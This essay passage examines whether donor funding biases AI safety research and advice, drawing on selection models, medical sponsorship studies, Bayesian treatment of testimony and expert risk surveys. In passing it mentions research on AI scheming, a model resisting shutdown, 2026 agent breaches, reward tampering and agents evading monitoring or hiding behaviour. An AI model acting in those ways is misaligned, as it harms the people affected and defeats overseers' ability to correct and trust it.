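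The new money is therefore more likely to soften the field's demands than to make them more extreme. Transformer expected little of it to go to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone does not prove this, since Coefficient Giving could also have thought that protests were ineffective or a pause unachievable.

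Statements by AI executives partly support the idea that commercial success softens their warnings. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, when OpenAI was far more valuable, he said he did not think people would go extinct. The pattern is not reliable, because both he and Amodei spoke publicly about the dangers again in September 2026, when their companies were worth more than ever.

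TNW warned that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. Whether the case would grow stronger depends on why the shares fell. If investors concluded that AI was improving more slowly than they had hoped, there would be less danger to guard against and less need for the money. An AI accident that frightened investors would be much worse for the field, because safety groups would lose funding just when governments most wanted their help.

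## How funding can bias a field without dishonesty

Donors can shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind, because they decide who can afford to work in it full-time. When AI safety funders and grantees deny that money affects their advice, they are mostly responding to the cruder charge that donors tell people what to say.

### Four routes from money to opinion

The crude way for a donor to bias a field is to tell a grantee what to conclude. This requires a grantee willing to be dishonest, and it tends to leave evidence such as emails. The reporting on Horizon and RAND describes no case of it.

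Researchers can censor themselves without being told to, by dropping a finding they expect to cause trouble or never starting the project. The clearest account from the AI field concerns a company rather than a donor. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through research for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to take on. A grantee who has to reapply next year could also avoid projects that might cause trouble, even if no one reviews the work.

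Money can also influence which questions researchers ask, so a field can give a lopsided picture even if every answer is correct. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. The study could not show that company money caused this pattern, but a platform would prefer it because it draws attention to users and away from product design. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and notes that such research can be real and even important.

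AI safety donors influence which questions get studied. A donor who pays for research on extinction and not on biased hiring software will get more findings about extinction. Open Philanthropy made that choice openly, but a legislator reading the resulting reports may not remember that a donor chose the topic.

The last way funding can bias a field is through the choice of whom to fund. This is the hardest to see from outside because the people chosen can truthfully say the money did not affect them.

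### Industrial selection

The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017) explained this last route in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with a case from medicine. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs could be dangerous and judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which they could learn in days or weeks.

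Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and sat on government advisory panels. His views were the same as before the companies approached him. The quick method became standard even among researchers who took no company money. A large trial, published in 1989, found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

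Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen even if funding had no effect at all on what any researcher believed. It has 20 researchers and two options, a drug that works 45% of the time and no treatment, which works 50% of the time. It runs in rounds:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently think is better, in 50 to 100 trials, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
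2. Each researcher's method has a built-in bias. The success rate it produces for each option comes from a normal distribution centred on the true rate, with variance σ². Some honest methods therefore make the drug look better than it is.
3. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes the vacant place and copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying researcher *k* is Eₖ / ΣE, where E is the number of trials a researcher runs per round, so productive researchers train more successors.
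4. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, a researcher qualifies by measuring above 48%.

The company's money adds favourable data straight away and also makes the funded researchers more likely to train the next generation. A researcher who runs 75 trials a round and gets money for another 100 becomes 2.3 times as likely to pass on their method as an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

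Even without the company, the simulated researchers were less likely to settle on the better option when their methods varied more. Company funding made them less likely still, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. When σ² was zero, everyone's method was equally accurate, so the company could not influence the result by choosing whom to fund.

The simulation shows that selection alone can mislead an honest field, but not how much selection has misled any real one. It assumes that the funder prefers the wrong answer. A donor who favoured the more accurate methods would help the field reach the truth sooner.

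An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose there are 100 honest researchers, of whom 30 think the risk from AI is high and 70 think it is low. A donor funds 60% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others, which comes to 18 and 7 people. Of the 25 who get funding, 72% think the risk is high, compared with 30% of the whole field, and nobody has changed their mind. In general, the odds among the funded equal the odds in the field multiplied by the ratio of the two funding rates:

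30/70 × 60/10 = 18/7

Anyone who knew the two rates could recover the original 30 and 70 by dividing 18 by 0.6 and 7 by 0.1. But outsiders rarely know the rates, and they meet the 25 people with jobs at think tanks, not the 75 who did something else.

This can happen even if the donor isn't prejudiced. If 60% of the worried researchers applied and only 10% of the others did, a donor who funded every applicant would end up with the same 25 people. Such a gap in application rates seems quite likely in practice, since people who think a danger is small seldom want to spend their careers on it.

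Over time the field can change. If each of the 25 funded researchers trains two students who adopt their teacher's view, and the unfunded researchers train none, the field grows to 150 people. Of these, 66 (44%) think the risk is high, up from 30%, even though no researcher has changed their mind.

### How large funding effects are elsewhere

A funding effect is a measured tendency of research or advice to favour the interests or views of whoever paid for it. The best measurements come from medicine, where most trial reports name their sponsor and many trials are similar enough to compare. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, pooled 75 papers in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies funded in other ways. They covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption,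 the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
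| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The result on harms is too uncertain to use.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias must therefore come mostly from things those checks don't cover, such as the choice of what to compare or what to publish. The researcher Oostrom found evidence that the choice of what to publish matters by studying psychiatric drugs, where different funders have paid for similar trials of the same drugs. Oostrom told Drug Discovery News, in *Sponsorship effect*, that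 most of the effect came from publication bias, meaning that unfavourable results were less likely to be published.

American companies' gifts to nonprofits offer a closer parallel to policy advocacy. Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched these comments to grants from the charitable foundations of large companies. The sample contained 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once between 2003 and 2016.

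After receiving a gift from a company, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company and nonprofit across years, so a lasting shared interest can't explain the increase. The nonprofit's comments also read more like the company's, especially in the year after the gift. When a recent grantee of the company had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

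Bertrand and colleagues considered that nonprofits might sell their comments, or that companies might give money to nonprofits that already agree with them and so help them speak up. The second explanation looks like Holman and Bruner's selection and would be more innocent, but companies would have had to time their gifts very precisely to the moments of agreement. Even if the second explanation is right, regulators could be misled, because they tend to treat nonprofits as independent and usually don't know about the grants.

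### Donors without a product

These ratios don't apply directly to AI safety. A drug company loses sales when a trial fails, but Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose nothing comparable if someone proved advanced AI safe, and their Anthropic shares would probably rise. A donor who sincerely fears extinction should be glad to learn that the fear was mistaken, and could then fund other causes, such as fighting malaria.

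Open Philanthropy has acted on this logic at least once. In 2023 it paid $225,000 in prizes for six essays in a contest for arguments that could change its views on AI risk and on how soon advanced AI might arrive, according to a summary titled *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

People can be attached to a belief even when they have nothing to sell. A grantmaker who has spent ten years on AI risk would find it painful to conclude that the risk was small, and might also lose their job. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch for signs of AI escaping human control, recommends philanthropic funding because it would keep the body from depending on the companies it monitors. It also warns that AI safety philanthropy is "not ideologically neutral", and that donors' assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk could affect what the body looks for and how it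 presents its findings. The donors are also concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain.

Selection can also bias research on AI risk more easily than research in medicine. The heart drugs were eventually tested in a trial that counted deaths. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction would happen only once, so funders get almost no feedback on whether their strategy is right. The field also began without university courses, credentials or a record of past successes, so early funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility. A grantmaker in that position has to judge whose reasoning is sound, and most people find reasoning sounder when they agree with its conclusion. These donors therefore probably have a weaker motive than a drug company to bias the evidence, but fewer safeguards against biasing it by accident.

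### The shared culture of AI safety

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, describes the AI safety field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper identifies four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Donors support many of the places this student passes through, though nobody pays the student to believe anything. Someone who found the early reading unconvincing would probably have dropped out long before applying for a grant.

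Campos and Schiff report a harsher description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", a criticism they attribute to Lazar and Nelson in *AI safety on whose terms?* They think the culture of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, is partly responsible. Rationalists value quantitative reasoning and claim to welcome inconvenient truths, which should protect them against groupthink if they live up to those values.

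Transformer's article quotes Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, as saying it was "just so much easier" to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers. The article also cites a paper on research into scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when researchers who wanted a particular result read too much into what they saw. It takes the danger seriously, but notes that a small, overlapping set of people, already convinced that very powerful AI is near, write most of the papers claiming to find scheming.

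Some of the pressure comes from funders' preferences for certain topics, which can narrow a field even among people who agree that the danger is real. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks runs a competing research programme, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is also prominent in warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

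But "monoculture" is an exaggeration. Campos and Schiff describe long-running disputes over whether Anthropic and OpenAI do more good than harm, how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, and whether to halt its development. Someone who wants to stop all frontier training would give a senator the opposite advice from someone who works on safety at Anthropic, even if both have read the same books.

### Selection need not favour the loudest alarm

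The people most frightened of AI have mostly not received the most money, which suggests that donors don't simply reward fear. In Campos and Schiff's history, influence moved in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI, which thought the problem extremely difficult, to a less pessimistic group that included Karnofsky and Dario Amodei and expected AI to improve gradually. Under Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy then became the field's main funder and had granted it $330 million by 2023. Some of this money went to MIRI, but Open Philanthropy's rise strengthened the more moderate group.

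Protest groups have had less success raising money. Campos and Schiff describe the largest public movement on AI safety as very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts. They suggest that the donors' close ties to AI companies may limit funding for campaigns those companies would see as too hostile. Coefficient Giving refused to fund PauseAI US, and Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone. Both decisions are consistent with that suggestion, though each has other possible explanations.

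Suppose that in the invented example, 20 of the 30 worried researchers want safety tests and 10 want a complete halt, and that the donor funds 16 of the first group and 2 of the second. The donor still funds 18 worried researchers, but 89% of them want tests, compared with 67% of the worried researchers in the field. Legislators would then hear too much alarm overall but too little support for a halt, and would probably conclude that even worried experts were content with testing.

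Company funding has the opposite effect, favoring optimistic claims about AI. Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was much lower than the bar for discussing its downsides. AI companies employ many of the people who know the technology best, so legislators who corrected only for philanthropic funding would leave this bias in place.

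### Which safeguards help

Disclosure is the most common remedy, and it is useful. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive who, while the company was funding advocates for its weedkiller, wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background". A regulator who knew about the money would have read those advocates differently. But voluntary disclosure misses a lot. Among the social media papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, 227 declared no competing interests, and 42% of those had a tie that the journals' own rules required the researchers to disclose.

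Even full disclosure of funding does little to address selection. If all 25 funded researchers in the example named the donor in every paper, readers would still not know about the other 75. Donors would help more by publishing how many people applied, on what subjects, and how many they turned down.

Unrestricted grants lasting several years should reduce self-censorship, as CSET's first $55 million probably did. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well this works. Such grants also don't address bias in who gets funded, and could make it worse by keeping the donor's early favourites in place for longer.

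Having several donors reduces bias if they want different things. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* provides some support for this from medicine. Among 409 company-sponsored trials, 92% of those funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. That is still high, and mixed funding might not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to fund alone the trials they are surest of.

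Holman and Bruner simulated an independent agency that gave money to any researcher running more than 75 trials a round. This made the simulated field less accurate, because some researchers passed the threshold only with the company's money and so were funded twice. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging applicants, the field became considerably more accurate.

A new AI safety donor who looks for people with strong track records could easily make the same mistake, since Open Philanthropy paid for many of those records. Ignoring all the work it funded would be harsh on good researchers, and because it supplies about half the field's money, some applicants would have almost nothing left to show. It would be more practical to reserve part of the budget for people from outside the field and have outsiders choose them. Funders with different origins would also help. *EA as a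 Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names government AI safety institutes and the Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations as possible counterweights. These would add more independence than another donor who hires from the same forums.

Funding critics is the most direct remedy for selection, because it changes who gets heard. Transformer's article is a modest success, since it criticises a field that the outlet's own main funder also funds. But it criticises the field's habits and still treats the danger from AI as worth attention. Funding someone who thinks concern about that danger is misguided would be a harder test.

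Well-qualified sceptics could enter the 2023 essay competition, but a prize could not support a career. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists top awards of $50,000 each, enough to pay for an essay and perhaps a few months of further work. The whole prize fund was less than 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy had spent on the field by then. A few permanent posts for sceptics, with someone other than the donor choosing them, would cost more and be much more convincing.

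### How to measure the effect in AI risk research

No published study appears to have measured a funding effect in research on AI risk. The nearest is probably *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which compares the citations made and received by AI papers with company, public and other funding. It measures attention rather than conclusions, and it isn't about risk. Any claim about whether donors have biased the field is therefore a guess for now, although the collapse of FTX gives some evidence that its grantees weren't just saying what they were paid to say.

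A good study would start by collecting papers and policy reports on AI risk and matching their authors to public grant records. Readers who did not know the funders would then score each one on how serious a risk it described. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded work would probably find a large gap, but wouldn't show what caused it. Following Oostrom, the researchers could compare only groups with different funders that had tested the same AI model for the same dangerous behaviour.

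Researchers would also need to follow people over time, as Bertrand and colleagues followed pairs of companies and nonprofits. It would be most useful to compare what applicants who narrowly won a grant and applicants who narrowly missed one wrote before and after the decision. The two groups should be similar at the start, so later differences would mostly come from the money. Comparing the earlier work of all the winners with that of all the rejected applicants would measure how the donor selects people.

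| Finding | Most likely route |
|---|---|
| Narrow winners' conclusions move towards the donor's view after the grant | Instruction or self-censorship |
| Narrow winners change subject but not their view of the risk | Choice of questions |
| Winners as a whole were already more worried than rejected applicants | Choice of people |

The first finding would need careful interpretation, because a grant also gives people time to study a subject, and they might honestly change their minds. Interviews could help show whether they had. The study would also miss people who never applied, so it would need a survey of AI researchers in general to show how much the applicants already differed from other researchers.

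The main obstacle is that only the funders have the rejected applications. Coefficient Giving could share its own in confidence with an outside team and have no veto over the results. The work would cost very little relative to its AI budget, though someone else should probably pay for it.

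## What funding ties say about whether the risk claims are true

Even if researchers ran such a study and found that donors had biased work on AI risk, the risk could still be real. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from.

Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't settle whether the position is right, and neither would her courage if taking it had lost her campaign contributions. Likewise, neither Moskovitz's sincerity nor his Anthropic shares show whether AI is dangerous.

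Klement argues that a critic can infer that a belief is false from its origin only if its source is wrong much more often than it is right. A Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time, so getting a belief from one does not show that the belief is false. Nobody has shown that AI safety donors are wrong much more often than they are right.

### When the origin of a belief does matter

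The source of a belief matters when someone uses the belief itself as evidence. Someone who argues that "so many experts fear extinction that there must be something in it" assumes that the experts are worried because they have seen good evidence. On Klement's account, a critic can reply that something else, such as grants, explains the worry better. If the critic is right, the argument fails, though the experts may still be right about the risk. Sacks's complaint about donors' money could be a fair reply to an argument based on how many experts are worried, but it can't show that AI is safe.

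The source of a claim also matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. A circumstantial ad hominem answers an argument by pointing to the speaker's situation, such as a financial interest. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, defends some of these replies, though textbooks often treat them as fallacies. People are usually truthful when they have nothing to gain, so their word is normally some evidence. A vested interest weakens that evidence, so a listener with no other reason to believe the speaker's premises can reasonably doubt them.

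Bondy's example is a mother whose daughter denies stealing her sister's shoes, saying she was asleep. The mother has only the girl's word, so it matters which daughter usually tells the truth. That would hardly matter if a camera had filmed the bedroom.

If a funded researcher reports that a model resisted being shut down and publishes the code, the funding matters little because other people can repeat the test. It matters a lot when a funded adviser tells a senator about a dangerous result from a test that nobody else can see. In practice, listeners may not distinguish between these cases. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

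### How much a funded warning is worth

Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence, can take account of how reliable a source is, as Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

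To take invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. An independent expert would issue a warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. The warning is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it raises the legislator's odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. A funded advocate would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. That warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it instead would raise the probability from 20% to about 27%.

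| What the legislator hears | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert warns | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| Funded advocate warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Funded advocate reassures | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

The advocate doesn't have to be lying, since the donor may have funded only people who were already worried.

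A legislator who first takes the advocate for an independent expert and then learns about the funding should lower their belief from 71% to 27%. That is still above the 20% they started with, though a drop that large could easily feel like a refutation. The warning would count against the danger only if its ratio were below 1, meaning that advocates were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was real.

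The last row shows why dissent from a funded person deserves attention. An advocate who risks a job by saying the danger is small provides much stronger evidence than one who repeats the expected warning. Medicine has a similar pattern. In a study of reports on new cancer drugs, cited by Goldman (2001) in *Experts*, 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Doctors therefore have good reason to take notice when a company-sponsored report is unfavourable.

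Nobody knows the real ratios for AI safety advocates, but they must vary from one advocate to another. A careful researcher with a secure grant might have a ratio close to the independent expert's, while a spokesperson hired to promote one bill might have a ratio barely above 1.

### Counting voices

Now suppose the legislator hears ten advocates who share one funder. If each advocate's claim had a ratio of 1.5 and all ten were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the legislator's belief would rise from 20% to about 94%. If the other nine only repeat the first, the ratio remains 1.5 and the belief should rise only to 27%.

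Goldman shows why with two experts, X and Y. Once a listener knows that X believes a claim, Y's agreement adds a second ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement is useful only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistake, either by gathering separate evidence or by testing X's reasons.

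Most real groups fall in between. If each of the nine other advocates contributed a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 3.5 and the legislator's belief would be about 47%. The same ten warnings can justify a belief anywhere from 27% to 94%, depending on how the advocates reached their views.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle does not always hold. It might fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because their choice would then be evidence that the leader is reliable. A newcomer's opinion could therefore carry some weight if they read widely before joining the AI safety field, but much less if they met only one school of thought.

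Estimates from AI models are an extreme example of dependence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the same question about extinction. The models learned from much of the same human writing, probably including earlier estimates of this risk, so their answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent estimates would be.

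Sharing a funder doesn't automatically make people's views dependent on each other. Two laboratories with the same donor can run separate experiments and find each other's errors. Advocates can also have different donors but take their views from the same book, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In AI safety, common reading and training probably create more dependence than common funding. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for an outsider to detect, because the other experts they might consult share it.

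A legislator can't calculate these ratios, but can check whether advocates held the belief before they received funding, whether people outside the funded network share it, and whether predictions based on it have come true.

### Did the belief come before the money?

The field's founders, such as those at MIRI, were worried by 2005, a decade before the large grants began. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were already concerned about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or considered it science fiction (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). According to Smith, Alexander Berger was a bit sceptical of the focus on subjects like AI when he joined what is now Coefficient Giving.

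So the donors' money did not create the original belief. But salaries could have influenced people who joined later, when the field already paid well. The original belief may also have been poorly supported, since in 2005 there were no AI systems on which anyone could test it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% each time, though Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety grew enormously over that period. If the money had been spreading fear of extinction among AI researchers generally, the median should have risen.

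Other answers did change. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Donors may have contributed to these changes, but so may the large increase in AI's capabilities over those years.

### Do people outside the network hold it?

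The 2023 survey is also the best evidence on this question. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. They asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, and 38% of participants gave them at least a 10% chance. The median answers to three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power were 5% or 10%.

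Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for this survey, so the main evidence that outsiders share the network's concern comes from research the network funded. The survey deserves the same scrutiny as any other funded work.

The survey result holds up fairly well. AI Impacts, the Berkeley group that runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that much of the money went on paying participants, so that people without strong views would answer too. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce the result. The group has published the anonymised data, so sceptics can check it.

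The survey's questions are a bigger weakness than its funding. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions assume AI will eventually be able to do every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Answers can also depend on small changes in wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked.

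Surveys that ask different groups or different questions give a more mixed picture. The first five rows come from Grace and colleagues.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people | Median 5% |
| 524 AI researchers, 2019 | Much the same | Median 2% |
| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
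| AI experts in a forecasting study, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 88 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| 3,718 AI researchers, in a survey by University College London | What worries you most about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes the last of these surveys and considers it a corrective to the headlines about extinction. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often as extinction. AI Impacts reports a 4% response rate for what appears to be the same survey and 15% for its own.

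The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. But they don't support everything advocates say about expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. More accurately, many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible and want more work on preventing it, but few think of it first. In the 2023 survey, 55% also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

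Some of the best-known scientists in AI share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and they made their reputations long before AI safety grants existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe of 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, has taken money from some of the same donors, but he gave his 20% estimate in 2023.

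Hinton and Bengio reached this view without depending on the donors for their careers, but LeCun, who is equally distinguished, rejects it. His figure is about 2,000 times lower than Bengio's, so at least one of them must be badly wrong, and their prizes don't indicate which.

### Have its predictions come true?

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence available to someone who can't judge experts' reasoning. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed this way because nobody would be left to check, but the argument for extinction risk includes earlier steps that people can observe.

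One step in the argument for AI risk is that AI will become very capable, perhaps sooner than most people expect. Mainstream researchers have often underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, but in the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047. In 2023 they also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses alongside mathematicians' fears for their profession. This supports the people who wanted to prepare early, but a system can be very good at mathematics without being dangerous.

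The more important claim is that capable systems will act against their developers' wishes. In the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches of 2026, agents caused harm that their developers had not intended, though the breaches don't exactly match Karnofsky's example of a system tampering with its own reward. Berger told Smith that the world was now seeing "exactly the stuff" his colleagues had predicted many years earlier.

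Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence for these events doesn't depend on his word. OpenAI itself publicly reported its agents' misbehaviour, even though a company selling agents would have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

The incidents are weaker evidence for extinction than for the narrower claim that developers can't yet fully control their agents. Agents would probably misbehave this way if the extinction argument were right, but they might also do so if AI were only powerful, faulty software with too much access. If such incidents were twice as likely in the first case, they would raise someone's belief in the extinction argument from 20% to about 33%. The results of training against this behaviour would be more informative. The extinction argument would gain support if more capable models learned to hide the behaviour, and lose support if it steadily disappeared.

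Forecasts of extinction also differ in how much they risk being wrong. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several from 2026:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If his figure were exactly 10%, he would expect humanity to survive the decade 90% of the time, so survival would barely count against him.
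- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Three such years without a catastrophe would count heavily against him.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% but gave no date in the interview cited, so nobody can say when it would have failed.

Advocates could build a much better track record by making dated predictions about smaller things, such as how often AI agents will evade monitoring next year.

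### Claims that the risk is small

The same standard applies to people who profit from AI and say that it is safe. Roytburg, reporting Sacks's attack on the donors, noted that Sacks has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and close ties to Silicon Valley investors. Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". By the same reasoning, Sacks's business ties don't make him wrong about AI.

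The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from industry. Suppose a company lobbyist would offer reassurance 90% of the time if the risk were small and 60% of the time if it were large. Hearing that reassurance should lower a legislator's belief in the danger from 20% to about 14%. Equally confident reassurance from an independent expert, who would be 10 times as likely to give it if the risk were small, should lower the belief from 20% to about 2%. Ten lobbyists repeating one client's position should still leave the legislator at about 14%, but treating them as independent sources would lower the belief to less than 0.5%. This mistake is especially easy to make in Washington, where companies have far more lobbyists than safety groups do.

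Some people outside the AI industry also doubt that AI will cause extinction. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Deborah Raji, who wants stricter rules on the harms AI already causes, called the network's focus "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian called it "speculative science fiction". Neither was defending the AI companies, so their scepticism is stronger evidence than a lobbyist's. The superforecasters' low estimate also supports their doubts.

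The industry's record on predictions is mixed. The optimists expected that no AI system would cause a catastrophe on the scale that the warnings describe, and so far none has. But the 2026 incidents are evidence against the claim that developers already had their systems under control.

Warnings from AI companies are harder to weigh. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. Saying this may frighten customers and invite regulation, so his warning could be stronger evidence than a funded advocate's. But it could also advertise how powerful his product is, or encourage rules that his company can more easily afford to follow than its rivals can.

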